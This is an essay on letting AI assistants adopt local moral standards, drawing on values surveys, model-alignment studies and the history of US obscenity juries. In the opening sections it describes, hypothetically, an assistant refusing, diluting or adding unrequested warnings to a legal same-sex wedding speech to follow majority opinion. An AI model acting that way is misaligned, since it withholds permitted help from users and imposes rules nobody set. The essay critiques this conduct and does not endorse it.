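# Letting AI systems follow local community standards, and the risk of encoding prejudice

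## What it means for an AI system to follow a community's values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer people in most of the world's countries, and those people disagree about what adult children owe their parents, when a marriage may end and which couples may marry. Some companies, governments and researchers propose that an assistant should settle such questions by the norms of the region or community it serves. The legal term for such a norm is *community standard*, meaning a judgment about what is acceptable that someone attributes to a community as a whole. American juries apply one when they decide whether a book or film is obscene. An assistant shows *deference* when it follows the community's judgment on a value question instead of its developer's.

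Suppose a woman in Durban asks an assistant to help with a speech for her brother's wedding to another man. South Africa has allowed same-sex marriage since 2006, but 59% of South Africans oppose it, according to Pew Research Center's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage*, which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. An assistant that doesn't defer to local opinion asks how the couple met and writes the speech it would write for anyone. One that does defer might decline, write something warm but vague that calls the groom's husband a "friend", or write the full speech and add a paragraph warning that many guests will think the marriage wrong. Since the marriage is legal, the only reason for any of these responses would be that most South Africans oppose same-sex marriage.

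### Language, law and morals

*Localisation* means changing an AI system's behaviour for a country, region or community, and it covers very different changes. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) groups together speaking local languages with local accents, respecting local laws, and reflecting cultural norms and values.

Few people object when an AI system follows a community's surface conventions. A wedding speech in Durban, for example, may need to be in isiZulu, greet the elders before the couple and leave out jokes that only people in Ohio would understand. But surface conventions are not always easy to separate from moral questions. Whether to translate "husband" with the ordinary word for a husband or with a word for a companion is a moral choice as well as a choice of vocabulary.

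Obeying local law is different from following a community's values, because a company can comply with a law it thinks mistaken. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he could imagine ChatGPT presenting assisted dying as an option for a terminally ill adult in a country where the law allows it, though he added that he was thinking on the spot (The Singju Post, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, limits what localisation may change but makes an exception for legal compliance.

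Law and majority opinion often differ. In South Africa, the law on same-sex marriage is more permissive than public opinion. In Italy, 73% of people favour same-sex marriage, according to Pew Research Center, but the law does not allow it. In Nigeria, homosexuality is illegal and 2% of people support same-sex marriage, so an outsider who saw an assistant refuse to write the wedding speech could not tell whether it was following the law or majority opinion.

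The contested kind of localisation is adopting local moral judgments, and from here on "deference" means only that. Laws can encode prejudice too, but a law has a text, a legislature that passed it and usually a court that can hear complaints about it. A moral judgment that a developer attributes to "the community" may have none of these.

### What people do, what they approve and what they think others approve

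A developer who wants an AI system to follow a community's values has to decide what to look at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes between how people behave, what they personally believe people ought to do, and what they believe others believe people ought to do. These can be called common practice, the *private view* and the *perceived norm*. All three can differ in the same place at the same time.

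Many people in a community can misjudge what most others privately think, which social scientists call *pluralistic ignorance*. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 on women working outside the home. Only 4% had a wife who did, yet 82% agreed that women should be allowed to, and 92% underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The men were probably not just giving polite answers, because agreement was 80% in a version of the question that hid each man's individual reply.

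Suppose a Saudi woman asks an assistant whether she should apply for an office job. If "the community's standard" means common practice, the assistant advises her not to apply. If it means the private view of young husbands, the assistant encourages her. If it means the perceived norm, the assistant warns her about disapproval that mostly doesn't exist.

In a second experiment, with 500 men in Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues told half of the participants how many others in their session supported women's work. Of the men who were not told, 23% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. Underestimating others' support had kept some men from signing their wives up, and an assistant that repeated this mistaken belief to millions of people would presumably help to preserve that behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues also note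 that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, so a chatbot that followed the perceived norm that year would have been more segregationist than the white public was.

Private views are not always kinder than perceived norms. The majority of South Africans who oppose same-sex marriage were answering for themselves. Private views also depend on the question. A later Pew survey, reported in MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong*, found that 49% of South Africans consider homosexuality morally wrong, 10 points fewer than oppose same-sex marriage. Gallup's *Global Acceptance of Gay and Lesbian People* (2026) reports that across 120 countries, a median of 40% of adults call their local area a good place for gay and lesbian people to live, while 44% say it is not. Those respondents were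 judging their neighbours, so a developer who took the answers for the respondents' own opinions would be confusing the perceived norm with the private view.

A community's values also depend on where its boundary is drawn. In Taiwan, Pew Research Center found that three-quarters of adults under 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with only about a third of older adults. In Israel, 41% of Jews support it, compared with 8% of Muslims. Using a national figure for either place means choosing to treat the whole population as one community.

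### How local values get into a model

A language model picks up values along with grammar from the enormous body of text it first learns from, so later training never starts from a blank slate (*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 2026). Some of what a model picks up is hard to see in its writing. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Google model write academic introductions in the role of British or Chinese scholars. A simple classifier could tell the two nationalities apart from the model's internal activations about 97% of the time, although the finished texts showed no significant difference when compared sentence by sentence.

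The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Developers usually start by training the system to imitate example answers. Then people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers, and training pushes the system towards the preferred one. Either step can teach the system a particular morality. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* builds both kinds of training data from Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence.

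Example answers seem to shape a model's values more than ratings do. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training and asked them 550 value-laden questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classed each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. One Llama model, trained on real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral on immigration: the average probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on synthetic instructions moved towards support instead. Rating-based training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. It had more effect when the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values. Larger models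 may behave differently. Still, a developer who chooses a dataset to teach good manners in conversation may also change the model's position on immigration without noticing.

The easiest way for an operator to adapt a model to a community's values is to place a standing instruction, or *system prompt*, ahead of every conversation, which requires no training. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, described governments restricting some right and scored the replies of eleven models from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). Telling a model to be a staunch defender of individual rights, or of government authority, shifted its scores substantially. The language of the question also shifted scores substantially, though it was not meant as an instruction. Most models accepted restrictions more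 readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. This is also a kind of localisation, though presumably OpenAI did not intend it.

### The case for deference

The strongest reason to defer is that an assistant has to take some position. It can write the Durban speech, refuse it or write it with a warning, and each choice reflects somebody's morality. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that any shared AI system embeds decisions that some groups would have made differently, so every decision benefits some groups at the expense of others. In their view, people disagree about basic values and live together anyway because they have norms and institutions for handling conflict, so there is no hidden set of common values for a developer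 to find and install. A company that looks for the one correct set is therefore likely to impose one group's values on the rest. The paper adds that trying to please every audience with a single standard satisfies none of them. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many different systems, each adapted by the community that uses it.

If a model answers every question about immigration with deliberate neutrality, that is still a stance, and people who think the issue is urgent will notice.

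The next reason concerns who has the standing to choose an AI system's values. Altman told Carlson that OpenAI had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, but that he was the person to hold accountable for the final decisions, which he or the board could overrule. He wanted ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view (also reported in Fortune, 2025). This was candid, but it leaves open who gave a handful of executives in California the job of working out that average or choosing the weights, since nobody in Lagos or Jakarta voted for them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than a billion people use AI systems every month. The paper, some of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for many legitimate centres of oversight in place of one "moral chokepoint".

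Finally, studies repeatedly find that models' default values lean in the same cultural direction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of five GPT models with national value surveys, which found that all five were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the fit for 71–81% of countries in the later versions but did not remove the lean. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) made the same comparison with twelve models, including Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell on the side of the cultural map where surveys place societies that value self-expression over security.

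How far any one model leans is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers, from random variation and from rewording the prompt, with the spread between models, and found that the noise was larger in 42% of cases. Changing the prompt's tone could move a model as far as the distance between two real countries. The general direction of the lean has held up, but a model's exact position deserves little weight.

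This lean appears in models' advice as well as their survey answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (put the group first) to 5 (put the individual first), the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers overall, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. By contrast, the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being, which looks like an old stereotype. The comparison is rough because it matches, for example, advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce. Still, it offers some evidence for a Nigerian who suspects that the models' advice about family reflects foreign values.

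### When the standard is the majority's prejudice

The same audit shows the problem with simply closing the gap. One of its widest gaps, also 1.85 points, concerns whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. Jeripity Venkata counts this as misalignment with local values, which is correct when measured against the surveys. To close the gap, a developer would have to make the assistant more likely to tell women in the more traditional countries to stay at home, including many who ask because they want to work.

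A community standard may reflect the majority's hostility to a minority, or its disregard for it. This danger is *majority bias*. Disregard is easier to miss because it requires no ill will. Leibo and colleagues, who argue for local standards, cite research showing that thankless office chores fall more on women than on men, with everyone involved treating this as normal. They also acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. Developers cannot count on bad norms to die out by themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, norms that discriminate against women and minorities can survive even when they harm the society that keeps them.

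Carlson asked Altman whether he would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage "as most Africans are". Altman answered, "There's a version of that," and said that individual users should be free to have a problem with gay people without the AI calling them immoral. That position is defensible, but it doesn't answer Carlson's question. An AI that leaves a user's disapproval alone is tolerating that user, while one that applies the majority's disapproval to everyone in the country is deferring to the majority. "Everyone" includes the woman in Durban and her brother, who are as South African as their neighbours. Even in Nigeria, the 2% of adults who support same-sex marriage number well over a million.

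Not every unpopular local judgment is a prejudice. People can disapprove of gambling, or of speaking bluntly to a grandparent, without hostility to anyone, and Laukkonen and colleagues rightly warn against paternalism while also rejecting a naive relativism that satisfies any preference. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling prejudice from honest moral disagreement, but a poll can't make that distinction because it records how many people disapprove, not why. According to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026), 57% of Americans opposed same-sex marriage and 35% favoured it in 2001; by 2023, 63% were in favour. An assistant that deferred to American opinion would have held back on the wedding speech in 2001 and written it readily in 2023. If the opposition in 2001 was prejudice, the fact that most Americans shared it didn't change that.

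## American obscenity juries

Since 1957, American judges have told juries to decide whether a book, film or picture is obscene by the standards of their community. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover obscenity, so a jury that finds a magazine obscene can send its seller to prison. These cases provide an unusually full record of deference to local opinion, because courts publish their reasons, convicted sellers appeal, and dissenting judges explain what they think went wrong.

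### From the most corruptible reader to the average one

Community standards entered the law as a protection for writers. English courts, and later many American ones, had followed *Regina v. Hicklin*, a case about *The Confessional Unmasked*, an anti-Catholic pamphlet on the questions priests asked women in confession. Mullin's *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* recounts that on 29 April 1868 Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn defined obscenity by its tendency to "deprave or corrupt" people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences". According to Hansard (1877), the defendant wanted to expose the confessional and did not sell the pamphlet for gain, but the judges still held that publishing it was a crime. A court that followed *Hicklin* could condemn a whole book because one passage might harm a child.

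Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, followed *Hicklin* reluctantly in *United States v. Kennerley* (1913). He complained that the rule would reduce the treatment of sex to the standard of a child's library. He thought "obscene" should instead mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame" that the community had reached. A jury would decide where that point lay, much as juries decide what counts as carelessness after an accident. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Reflections on Contemporary Community Standards* (1978) that Hand meant this to limit censorship, by protecting books that might corrupt somebody but did not offend current standards. Schauer thinks later courts misunderstood that purpose and kept the concept after it had stopped being useful.

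The Supreme Court adopted a version of Hand's idea in *Roth v. United States* (1957). It upheld the conviction of Samuel Roth, a New York publisher who had mailed an obscene book and circulars, but it rejected *Hicklin*. Jurors now had to decide whether the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to *prurient interest*, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The trial judge had told Roth's jurors that they alone were the judges of "the common conscience of the community".

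Under *Roth*, adults' reading no longer had to be suitable for children. The Court also declared that the Constitution protects "even ideas hateful to the prevailing climate of opinion". But it did not say how to treat material that shocks the average person and that a minority of adults enjoy.

For the next sixteen years the justices could not agree on a definition. From 1967 they resorted to overturning convictions without explanation whenever at least five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the material was protected. They decided 31 cases this way.

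### The Miller test

The definition that American courts still use came from a complaint about junk mail. The manager of a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, opened an envelope with his mother and found five explicit brochures advertising books and a film. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), five of the nine justices agreed that a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

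- **Prurient appeal.** An average person who applied contemporary community standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- **Patent offensiveness.** The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines the conduct in question.
- **Lack of serious value.** The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

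Jurors use community standards to judge whether material has prurient appeal and is patently offensive, but not whether it has serious value. The Supreme Court did not say this explicitly until Pope v. Illinois in 1987, fourteen years after Miller v. California set out the test.

Chief Justice Warren Burger defended varying standards on practical grounds. He wrote that what offends people is essentially a question of fact, and that the country is "simply too big and too diverse" for one answer. In his view, the people of Maine or Mississippi should not have to accept public displays that people tolerate in Las Vegas or New York. Two justices had argued in an earlier case that local standards would frighten sellers into avoiding some places. Burger replied that a national standard would also suppress material, by denying it to places that were willing to accept it. Leibo and colleagues make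 nearly the same argument for locally adapted AI systems.

A state or a city is diverse too, as Justice John Paul Stevens argued in his dissent in *Smith v. United States* (1977). The jury in *Miller* had applied the standard of all California, and Stevens doubted that any state was more culturally mixed. He imagined two jurors from the same city. One has seen respectable citizens going into adult theatres and concludes that anything goes. The other, from a quiet residential district, concludes that a magazine kept under the chemist's counter must be obscene.

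### What a juror has to do

Stevens was objecting to the conviction of Jerry Lee Smith, whose trial in Iowa illustrates the juror's task. In 1974 Smith mailed sexually explicit magazines and films from Des Moines to two small communities in the south of the state. The customers were postal inspectors using false names. Iowa did not then forbid supplying such material to adults, but federal law made it a crime to mail anything obscene. The prosecution offered no evidence of obscenity except the magazines and films themselves. The jury convicted Smith on all seven counts.

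A juror in an obscenity case has to decide which community to consider, and the judge does not have to name one. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court approved an instruction to apply "community standards" without specifying a community. According to *Hamling v. United States* (1974), jurors can draw on what they know of the average person in the "community or vicinage" (surrounding area) they come from. A state may instead specify a larger area, as California did in *Miller*.

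Children are not part of the community whose standards jurors apply. The trial judge in *Pinkus v. United States* (1978) had told the jurors to include them, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a conscientious jury might reach a much lower "average" with children in the calculation. Jurors must count both adults who shock easily and adults whom nothing shocks, but they must not use either group as the standard. Burger wrote in *Pinkus* that jurors should find the community's collective view "as best as it can be done", but nobody tells them how to combine a whole district's opinions into one average. The economist Alan Miller later proved a theorem about this problem.

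Jurors must also set aside their own opinions and apply the norm they perceive in their community. Stevens feared that they would misjudge that norm, as the Saudi men in Bursztyn and colleagues' survey misjudged theirs. A juror might like a film, wrongly assume that nobody else would, and keep quiet, especially if the first jurors to speak called it offensive. Stevens cited the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on how a group's opinion distorts its members' judgments. Researchers have since surveyed jurors and residents to find out how accurate such guesses are.

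Jurors may also mistake their own standards for the community's. *Pinkus* quotes Simon Sobeloff, a government lawyer who later became a judge, on the "reasonable man" of accident law. Sobeloff observed that everyone tends to see himself as the perfect example of that man, so the standard a juror adopts will resemble the juror. Someone who finds gay relationships disgusting may sincerely report that the community does too.

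Evidence could correct both mistakes, but the courts don't require any. In *Hamling* the defence offered a survey by a student in San Diego, who had asked people at random whether adults should be able to buy and view the material on trial. The judge kept it from the jury because it was not about national standards. The Supreme Court then decided that local standards were the right ones, and upheld the convictions anyway. Although the survey was weak evidence, it was an attempt to find out what San Diego residents privately thought, which is more than most obscenity juries hear. The jury did hear an expert describe what the city's adult bookshops sold, but that showed common practice rather than residents' private views.

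In *Smith* the defence asked the judge to find out whether the jurors knew the local standard, where they had learned it and what they took it to be. The judge refused, and the Supreme Court agreed that such questions were no more useful than asking jurors to define "reasonableness". The jurors could treat Iowa's decision not to restrict obscenity for adults as evidence of the local standard, but they were free to conclude that Iowans disapproved of what their legislature allowed. That conclusion is plausible, since a legislature may have other priorities. But it meant that the impressions of a few jurors outweighed the only formal decision the community had made on the subject.

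A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, so nobody can tell afterwards which community the jurors had in mind, whether they guessed its opinion correctly, or whether they disliked the defendant. Two juries may also reach opposite verdicts on the same work, which the Court accepts as a consequence of jury trial. Ronald Steiner's encyclopedia entry *Community Standards* (2009) quotes two First Amendment lawyers, Lawrence Walters and Clyde DeWitt, who describe juries in the same courthouse, before the same judge, that disagreed about the same film within weeks of each other.

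### What the community may not decide

Stevens thought this made the verdicts "effectively unreviewable". The majority disagreed, because the Court had ruled that juries could not decide some matters. Such limits are a *floor*, meaning that no local standard may override them.

*Jenkins* shows how one part of the floor works. A jury in Albany, Georgia, convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film that had appeared on many lists of the ten best films of 1971. According to the manager, it had already played in 29 Georgia towns. Georgia's lawyers argued that the conviction should stand because the jury had settled the question of fact. The justices watched the film themselves and reversed the conviction. They noted that the camera does not focus on the actors' bodies during the sex scenes, and that nudity alone is not obscene. Only "hard core" sexual conduct can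 count as patently offensive, regardless of local opinion. The Court added that even a unanimous jury could not convict someone over a picture of a woman with a bare midriff.

*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) concerned how juries should decide whether material has serious value. Attendants at two adult bookshops in Rockford, Illinois, had been tried for selling magazines to detectives. The judges at both trials told jurors to assess the magazines' value, as well as their offensiveness, by how ordinary adults in Illinois would view them. The Supreme Court held that using this standard for value was unconstitutional.

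*Miller* had already stated that the First Amendment protects a serious work whether or not most people approve of its ideas. Justice Byron White reasoned that a work's value therefore can't depend on "the degree of local acceptance it has won", and that the jury should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. Illinois replied that this was only another way of asking about the community. White disagreed, because a juror who hears "community standards" may feel bound to follow the prevailing local view without asking whether a reasonable person could disagree with it.

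There is a good reason to treat value and offence differently. Whether a picture offends people in Rockford is at least partly a fact about people in Rockford. But a novel that most of them find worthless may matter a great deal to the few who read it, and a majority vote on its value would decide the question for those readers too. Justice Harry Blackmun made this point most directly in a separate opinion, writing that a majority may not dictate to "discrete segments of the population" what value they may find in a work. His examples were art critics, literary scholars and scientists, but the argument also covers gay readers and rap fans.

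Justice Antonin Scalia voted with the majority but doubted that anyone can assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people have found "art in the replication of a soup can". Stevens, in dissent, worried that jurors would imagine the reasonable person as a member of the majority. Both objections are hard to dismiss. The rule forbids jurors to consult majority taste without giving them another to use, so much depends on whether the defence can find witnesses to explain why somebody values the work. The Court sent the two attendants' cases back to Illinois, where judges could uphold the convictions if no rational juror would have found value in the magazines.

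### When material crosses district lines

Local standards rest on the assumption that a work stays in one place, or at least that its seller chooses where to send it. In *Hamling*, the Supreme Court accepted that a national distributor might face a different standard in every federal district, so prosecutors could look for a district with a strict one.

Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a computer bulletin board, an early form of online service, from their home in Milpitas, California. Paying members dialled in by telephone to download sexually explicit pictures. A postal inspector in Memphis, Tennessee, joined under a false name, downloaded pictures and ordered videotapes. Federal prosecutors charged the couple in Memphis, where a jury convicted them in 1994. Robert went to prison for 37 months and Carleen for 30.

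On appeal, the Thomases argued that people who meet online form their own community, whose standards should apply. The federal appeals court for Tennessee rejected this argument in 1996, noting that the couple asked applicants for their addresses and could have turned away anyone from a district with strict standards. That reasoning fits a members' service better than a public website, whose owner may not know who is visiting. A company that runs an AI assistant usually knows at least roughly which country a user is in, so its position is closer to that of the Thomases.

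Steiner writes that the Justice Department routinely looks for conservative districts to prosecute pornography businesses in, and gives the example of federal agents in Pittsburgh who ordered films online from a Los Angeles producer. A producer who wants to avoid prosecution everywhere has to satisfy the strictest district or refuse to sell there. Deference to Memphis's standards then limits what people can see in San Francisco, which is the outcome Burger had said local standards would avoid.

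The Supreme Court considered the problem in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), a challenge to a law on web material harmful to children. A lower court had blocked the law because it would require every web page to satisfy the most restrictive community in the country. The justices held that the use of community standards did not by itself make the law unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why. Justice Stephen Breyer warned that local standards would give "the most puritan of communities" a veto over the internet. He preferred a national standard, which broadcast regulators already had.

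Appeals courts have since divided. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), a case about pornographic spam, the federal appeals court for the western states required a national standard for email and the internet. A year later, the appeals court that covers Florida refused to follow *Kilbride* and upheld the use of local standards against Paul Little, a Los Angeles pornographer whom prosecutors had tried in Tampa. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, so the relevant community can still depend on where the government files its case.

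### Gay magazines, rap and a graphic memoir

A case about a magazine for gay readers tested *Roth*'s promise to protect hateful ideas almost immediately. In 1954 the Los Angeles postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to carry an issue of the magazine, *ONE*. Its contents were tame even for the time. Olesen objected to a short story about love between two women, a comic poem about British aristocrats and an advertisement for a Swiss magazine. The federal appeals court sided with him in 1957. It called the story "cheap pornography" and stated majority bias as a legal principle, declaring that social standards are "fixed by and for the great majority" and not by or for a "hardened or weakened minority". In January 1958 the Supreme Court reversed the decision in *One, Inc. v. Olesen* with a single sentence that cited *Roth* and gave no other explanation.

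*Manual Enterprises v. Day* (1962) concerned three magazines of photographs of nearly naked men. The Post Office stopped a shipment of them after its judicial officer found that the magazines would arouse gay men and hold no interest for "sexually normal" people. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, but the justices could not agree on a reason. Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion, which only one colleague joined, applied a national standard of decency. Harlan found the magazines unpleasant and tawdry, but no more objectionable than the many pictures of naked women that society tolerated. This comparison was a simple and effective check on the judgment because it changed the sex of the model and kept the degree of nudity the same.

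Later the law became stricter on such material. In *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), a publisher of books about sadomasochism, fetishism and homosexuality argued that they would disgust the average person and so could not appeal to that person's prurient interest. The Court held that material aimed at a "clearly defined deviant sexual group" need only appeal to the prurient interest of that group's members. The judge in *Pinkus* similarly told jurors they could consider a picture's effect on members of such a group as well as on the average person. The Supreme Court approved this instruction but reversed the conviction because the judge had also mentioned children.

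The minority's arousal is enough to establish prurient appeal, but jurors judge offensiveness by the average person's reaction, on which the minority's tolerance has little effect. A gay man's interest in a magazine could therefore help to convict the person who sold it to him, while his belief that there was nothing wrong with it would hardly count. Evidence of open sale might not help the seller either. As Stevens noted in *Smith*, jurors could decide that items freely available in Iowa's shops appealed only to "a deviant minority of the community".

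In 1989 2 Live Crew, a Black rap group from Miami, released *As Nasty As They Wanna Be*, an album of sexually explicit songs. The sheriff of Broward County warned shops not to sell it, and the group sued him. In June 1990 a federal judge, Jose Gonzalez, ruled without a jury that the album was obscene. He defined the community as three counties in south Florida and assessed its standards partly from his own knowledge as a long-time resident. The group's witnesses had testified to the music's artistic value, while the sheriff had offered little more than the recording. In 1992 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling because a judge could not find that the album lacked artistic value just by listening to it.

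Two criminal trials took place in the meantime. Two days after the ruling, police arrested Charles Freeman, a Black record seller in Fort Lauderdale, for selling the album to an undercover officer. On 3 October 1990 a jury of six white people convicted him, and the judge later fined him $1,000. Freeman protested that the jurors did not represent the mainly Black neighbourhood around his shop. Some later accounts say that an appeal court overturned the conviction. Police had also arrested three members of the group after an adults-only concert in the same county, but another jury acquitted them on 20 October. Henry Louis Gates Jr., a scholar of African American literature, had testified that the lyrics parodied stereotypes and belonged to a Black tradition of boasting and exaggerated insult.

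A recent attempt to use obscenity law against a book about a minority failed before it reached a jury. *Gender Queer* is a comic-strip memoir by Maia Kobabe, who is nonbinary, and includes a few sexual drawings. In 2022 a Republican congressional candidate in Virginia Beach and his lawyer, a state legislator, asked a court to declare it obscene under an old state law, along with a fantasy novel by Sarah J. Maas. They also wanted to stop the bookseller Barnes & Noble from selling either book to minors without parental consent. A judge at first found probable cause to think the books obscene, but that August she dismissed both cases. She held that the law was unconstitutional, partly because it could criminalize booksellers who did not know a book was obscene, and that the petitions had not made out a case for obscenity anyway.

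### How much of this was prejudice

These cases show that an official can attribute a prejudice to "the community" without checking whether the community shares it. They do not prove that local juries punish minorities. *ONE* and the photography magazines never came before a jury. Federal postal officials condemned them, lower federal courts agreed, and neither consulted the public. The correction came from the Supreme Court, the body furthest removed from local opinion, and in *Gender Queer*'s case from a single state judge who applied the constitutional limits.

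Freeman's conviction is more troubling. An all-white jury convicted a Black shopkeeper for selling Black music that many white residents disliked. But the jury that acquitted the musicians came from the same county in the same month, and it heard different evidence. Freeman's jury had a clear studio recording to judge, while the prosecution of the musicians relied on a poor tape of a live show, and Gates testified for the defense. Nobody can tell from two trials that differed in several ways how much race mattered. It may have mattered more in the choice of whom to prosecute. The group's defenders pointed out that police took no action against shops selling recordings by Andrew Dice Clay, a white comedian whose act was also notoriously crude.

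Some juries in conservative places refused to convict. Two days after Freeman's conviction, a jury in Cincinnati acquitted an art museum and its director, Dennis Barrie, over an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs. Prosecutors had objected to seven pictures. Five showed men in explicit, mostly sadomasochistic scenes, and two showed children with their genitals exposed. Cincinnati was known for being strict about pornography, and few of the jurors knew much about art. The defence called museum directors and critics to explain why the pictures mattered.

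Jurors told reporters afterwards that they had found the photographs both prurient and patently offensive, but acquitted because the prosecution had not convinced them that the pictures lacked artistic value. The verdict therefore does not show that Cincinnati tolerated gay sexuality. Barrie would have lost under the community's standard, as the jurors understood it. The rule that value does not depend on local approval saved him, as did the museum's ability to call many expert witnesses, which a record shop in Fort Lauderdale could not easily do.

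An acquittal in Provo, Utah, a largely Mormon city, counts in favour of community standards. According to Steiner, a video shop owner there used figures for how often residents watched pay-per-view pornography on local cable and in hotels, and the jury accepted that his films were consistent with the community's values. The evidence of common practice seems to have corrected a mistaken view of the local norm, because most people in Provo would probably have guessed that their neighbours watched much less. Such evidence helps a minority less. Few residents of a small town would want to watch a gay film, so its viewing figures would be low however tolerant the town was.

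Trial records also omit people who censored themselves to avoid prosecution. A shop that stopped stocking gay magazines after a warning from the sheriff produced no verdict, and neither did a publisher who cut a chapter. If most of the effect of prejudice came from this self-censorship, the court record would understate it. But appeal courts hear unusually contested cases, which may make routine jury decisions look worse than they were. The safest conclusion is that unpopular material did badly when the decision rested on what the majority would find offensive, and better when somebody had to compare it with similar material or explain its worth.

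### The law in 2025 and 2026

*Miller* remains the test for obscenity, and legislators have based new laws on it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The law covers material that is obscene for minors and defines it with an adapted version of *Miller* that keeps the references to the average person and "contemporary community standards". The justices did not decide which community's standards apply when the website is in another state.

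Some lawmakers want to define obscenity without reference to community standards. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Mary Miller of Illinois, both Republicans, introduced the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act in May 2025, after earlier versions had failed. The bill would write a single national definition into federal communications law. It would still require prurient appeal and a lack of serious value, but it mentions neither community standards nor patent offensiveness. A work would also have to depict sexual acts with "the objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify" someone's sexual desires. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

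A national definition would stop prosecutors from choosing a strict district, and no jury would have to guess what its neighbours find offensive. It would not necessarily help minorities. Most pornography is meant to arouse, so the new wording would cover much material that juries in tolerant cities would not now find obscene, including material made for gay adults. The verdict would then depend entirely on whether the work had serious value. Prosecutors would still choose which works to charge, and the bill would give them many more to choose from. However, Congress cannot remove a constitutional protection by statute, so while *Miller* stands, a defendant convicted under the new definition could appeal on the ground that no jury had found the work patently offensive by any community's standards.

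## Whether jurors know what their community thinks

The Supreme Court lets jurors in obscenity cases rely on what they already know of local opinion. In the 1980s researchers began to test that knowledge by asking residents what they found acceptable and what they thought others in the area found acceptable. If people know their community well, their estimates of how many residents accept something should be close to the number who say they do.

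### What residents say about themselves and their neighbours

In a survey published in 1983, researchers asked 750 people in Atlanta about their own standards and their community's standards for depictions of nudity, adultery, group sex, homosexuality and rape. Only depictions of rape personally offended more than 60% of respondents. There was little consistency between people's own standards and those they attributed to the community, and both varied with age, sex, race, education and religiosity. A jury that is older or more devout than its district may therefore misjudge the local standard even if every juror tries to set personal opinions aside.

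A 1990 study surveyed random samples of adults in Cincinnati, Columbus and Indianapolis. People's own standards were the best predictor of what they thought their community's standard was. Sobeloff had suspected something similar of people who try to imagine the "reasonable man". The respondents were also more permissive than prosecutors might have expected. Even in Cincinnati, which had a reputation for strictness, 77% said they should be able to see sex acts in films, videos or magazines if they wanted to.

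Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose everyone in a town rates their neighbours as two points stricter than themselves on a ten-point scale. Each person's opinion then predicts that person's guess perfectly, yet the guesses are on average two points too strict. A person's own opinion may also be the best predictor of their guess but still a weak one. Either way, a juror's estimate of the local standard depends partly on who the juror is.

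*Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), by Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues, describes their earlier experiment in Charlotte, North Carolina, in which residents watched films from a criminal case. Far more residents thought they should be allowed to watch the films than believed the community tolerated them. The researchers suspected that the authorities had led residents to underestimate their neighbours' tolerance. During the previous two years, local news had covered several obscenity arrests and a trial that ended in guilty verdicts, and residents may have concluded that their neighbours disapproved of such films. People who think they are in a minority tend to keep quiet, so nobody corrects the impression.

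If this explanation is right, prosecutors help create the standard that the next jury applies. A content rule on an AI system could have the same effect, because users who see an assistant refuse a topic may assume that people around them object to it.

### The Memphis experiment

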